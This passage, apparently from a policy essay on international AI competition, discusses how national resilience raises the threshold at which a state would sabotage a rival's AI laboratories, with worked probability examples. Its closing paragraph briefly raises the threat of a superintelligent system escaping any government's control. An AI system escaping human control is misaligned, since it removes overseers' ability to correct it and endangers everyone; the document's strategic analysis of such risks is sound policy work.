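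Resilience in either state can raise the threshold for sabotage. In the starting example, a state that halved the damage it would suffer from a rival's recursion would raise its own threshold from 20% to 40%, so it would no longer attack after one sign. If the rival also protected its laboratories well enough to cut the chance of successful sabotage from one half to one quarter, the threshold would rise to 80%, and even two independent signs would not be enough. A state can also start on its own defences without knowing what its rival is doing, which helps considerably when the evidence is poor. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, adds that preparing for accidents and misuse can itself be a competitive advantage.

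Mueller warns, however, that a state cannot both protect its AI industry as fully as possible from attack and leave it exposed to reassure a rival. Dispersed and hidden data centres are harder to sabotage, but a rival might take them as evidence of a secret project. Better cyber defences and plans for restoring power after an attack would cause less alarm, because they hide little that a rival could otherwise see and give away little about the research.

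Resilience is a better protection against domination by a rival than against a rival losing control of its AI. A country can prepare for a stronger China or United States by securing its nuclear forces and power grid. It is much less clear what would protect it from a superintelligent system that no government controlled, and because resilience does not slow research, it would do nothing to stop a rival from building one.
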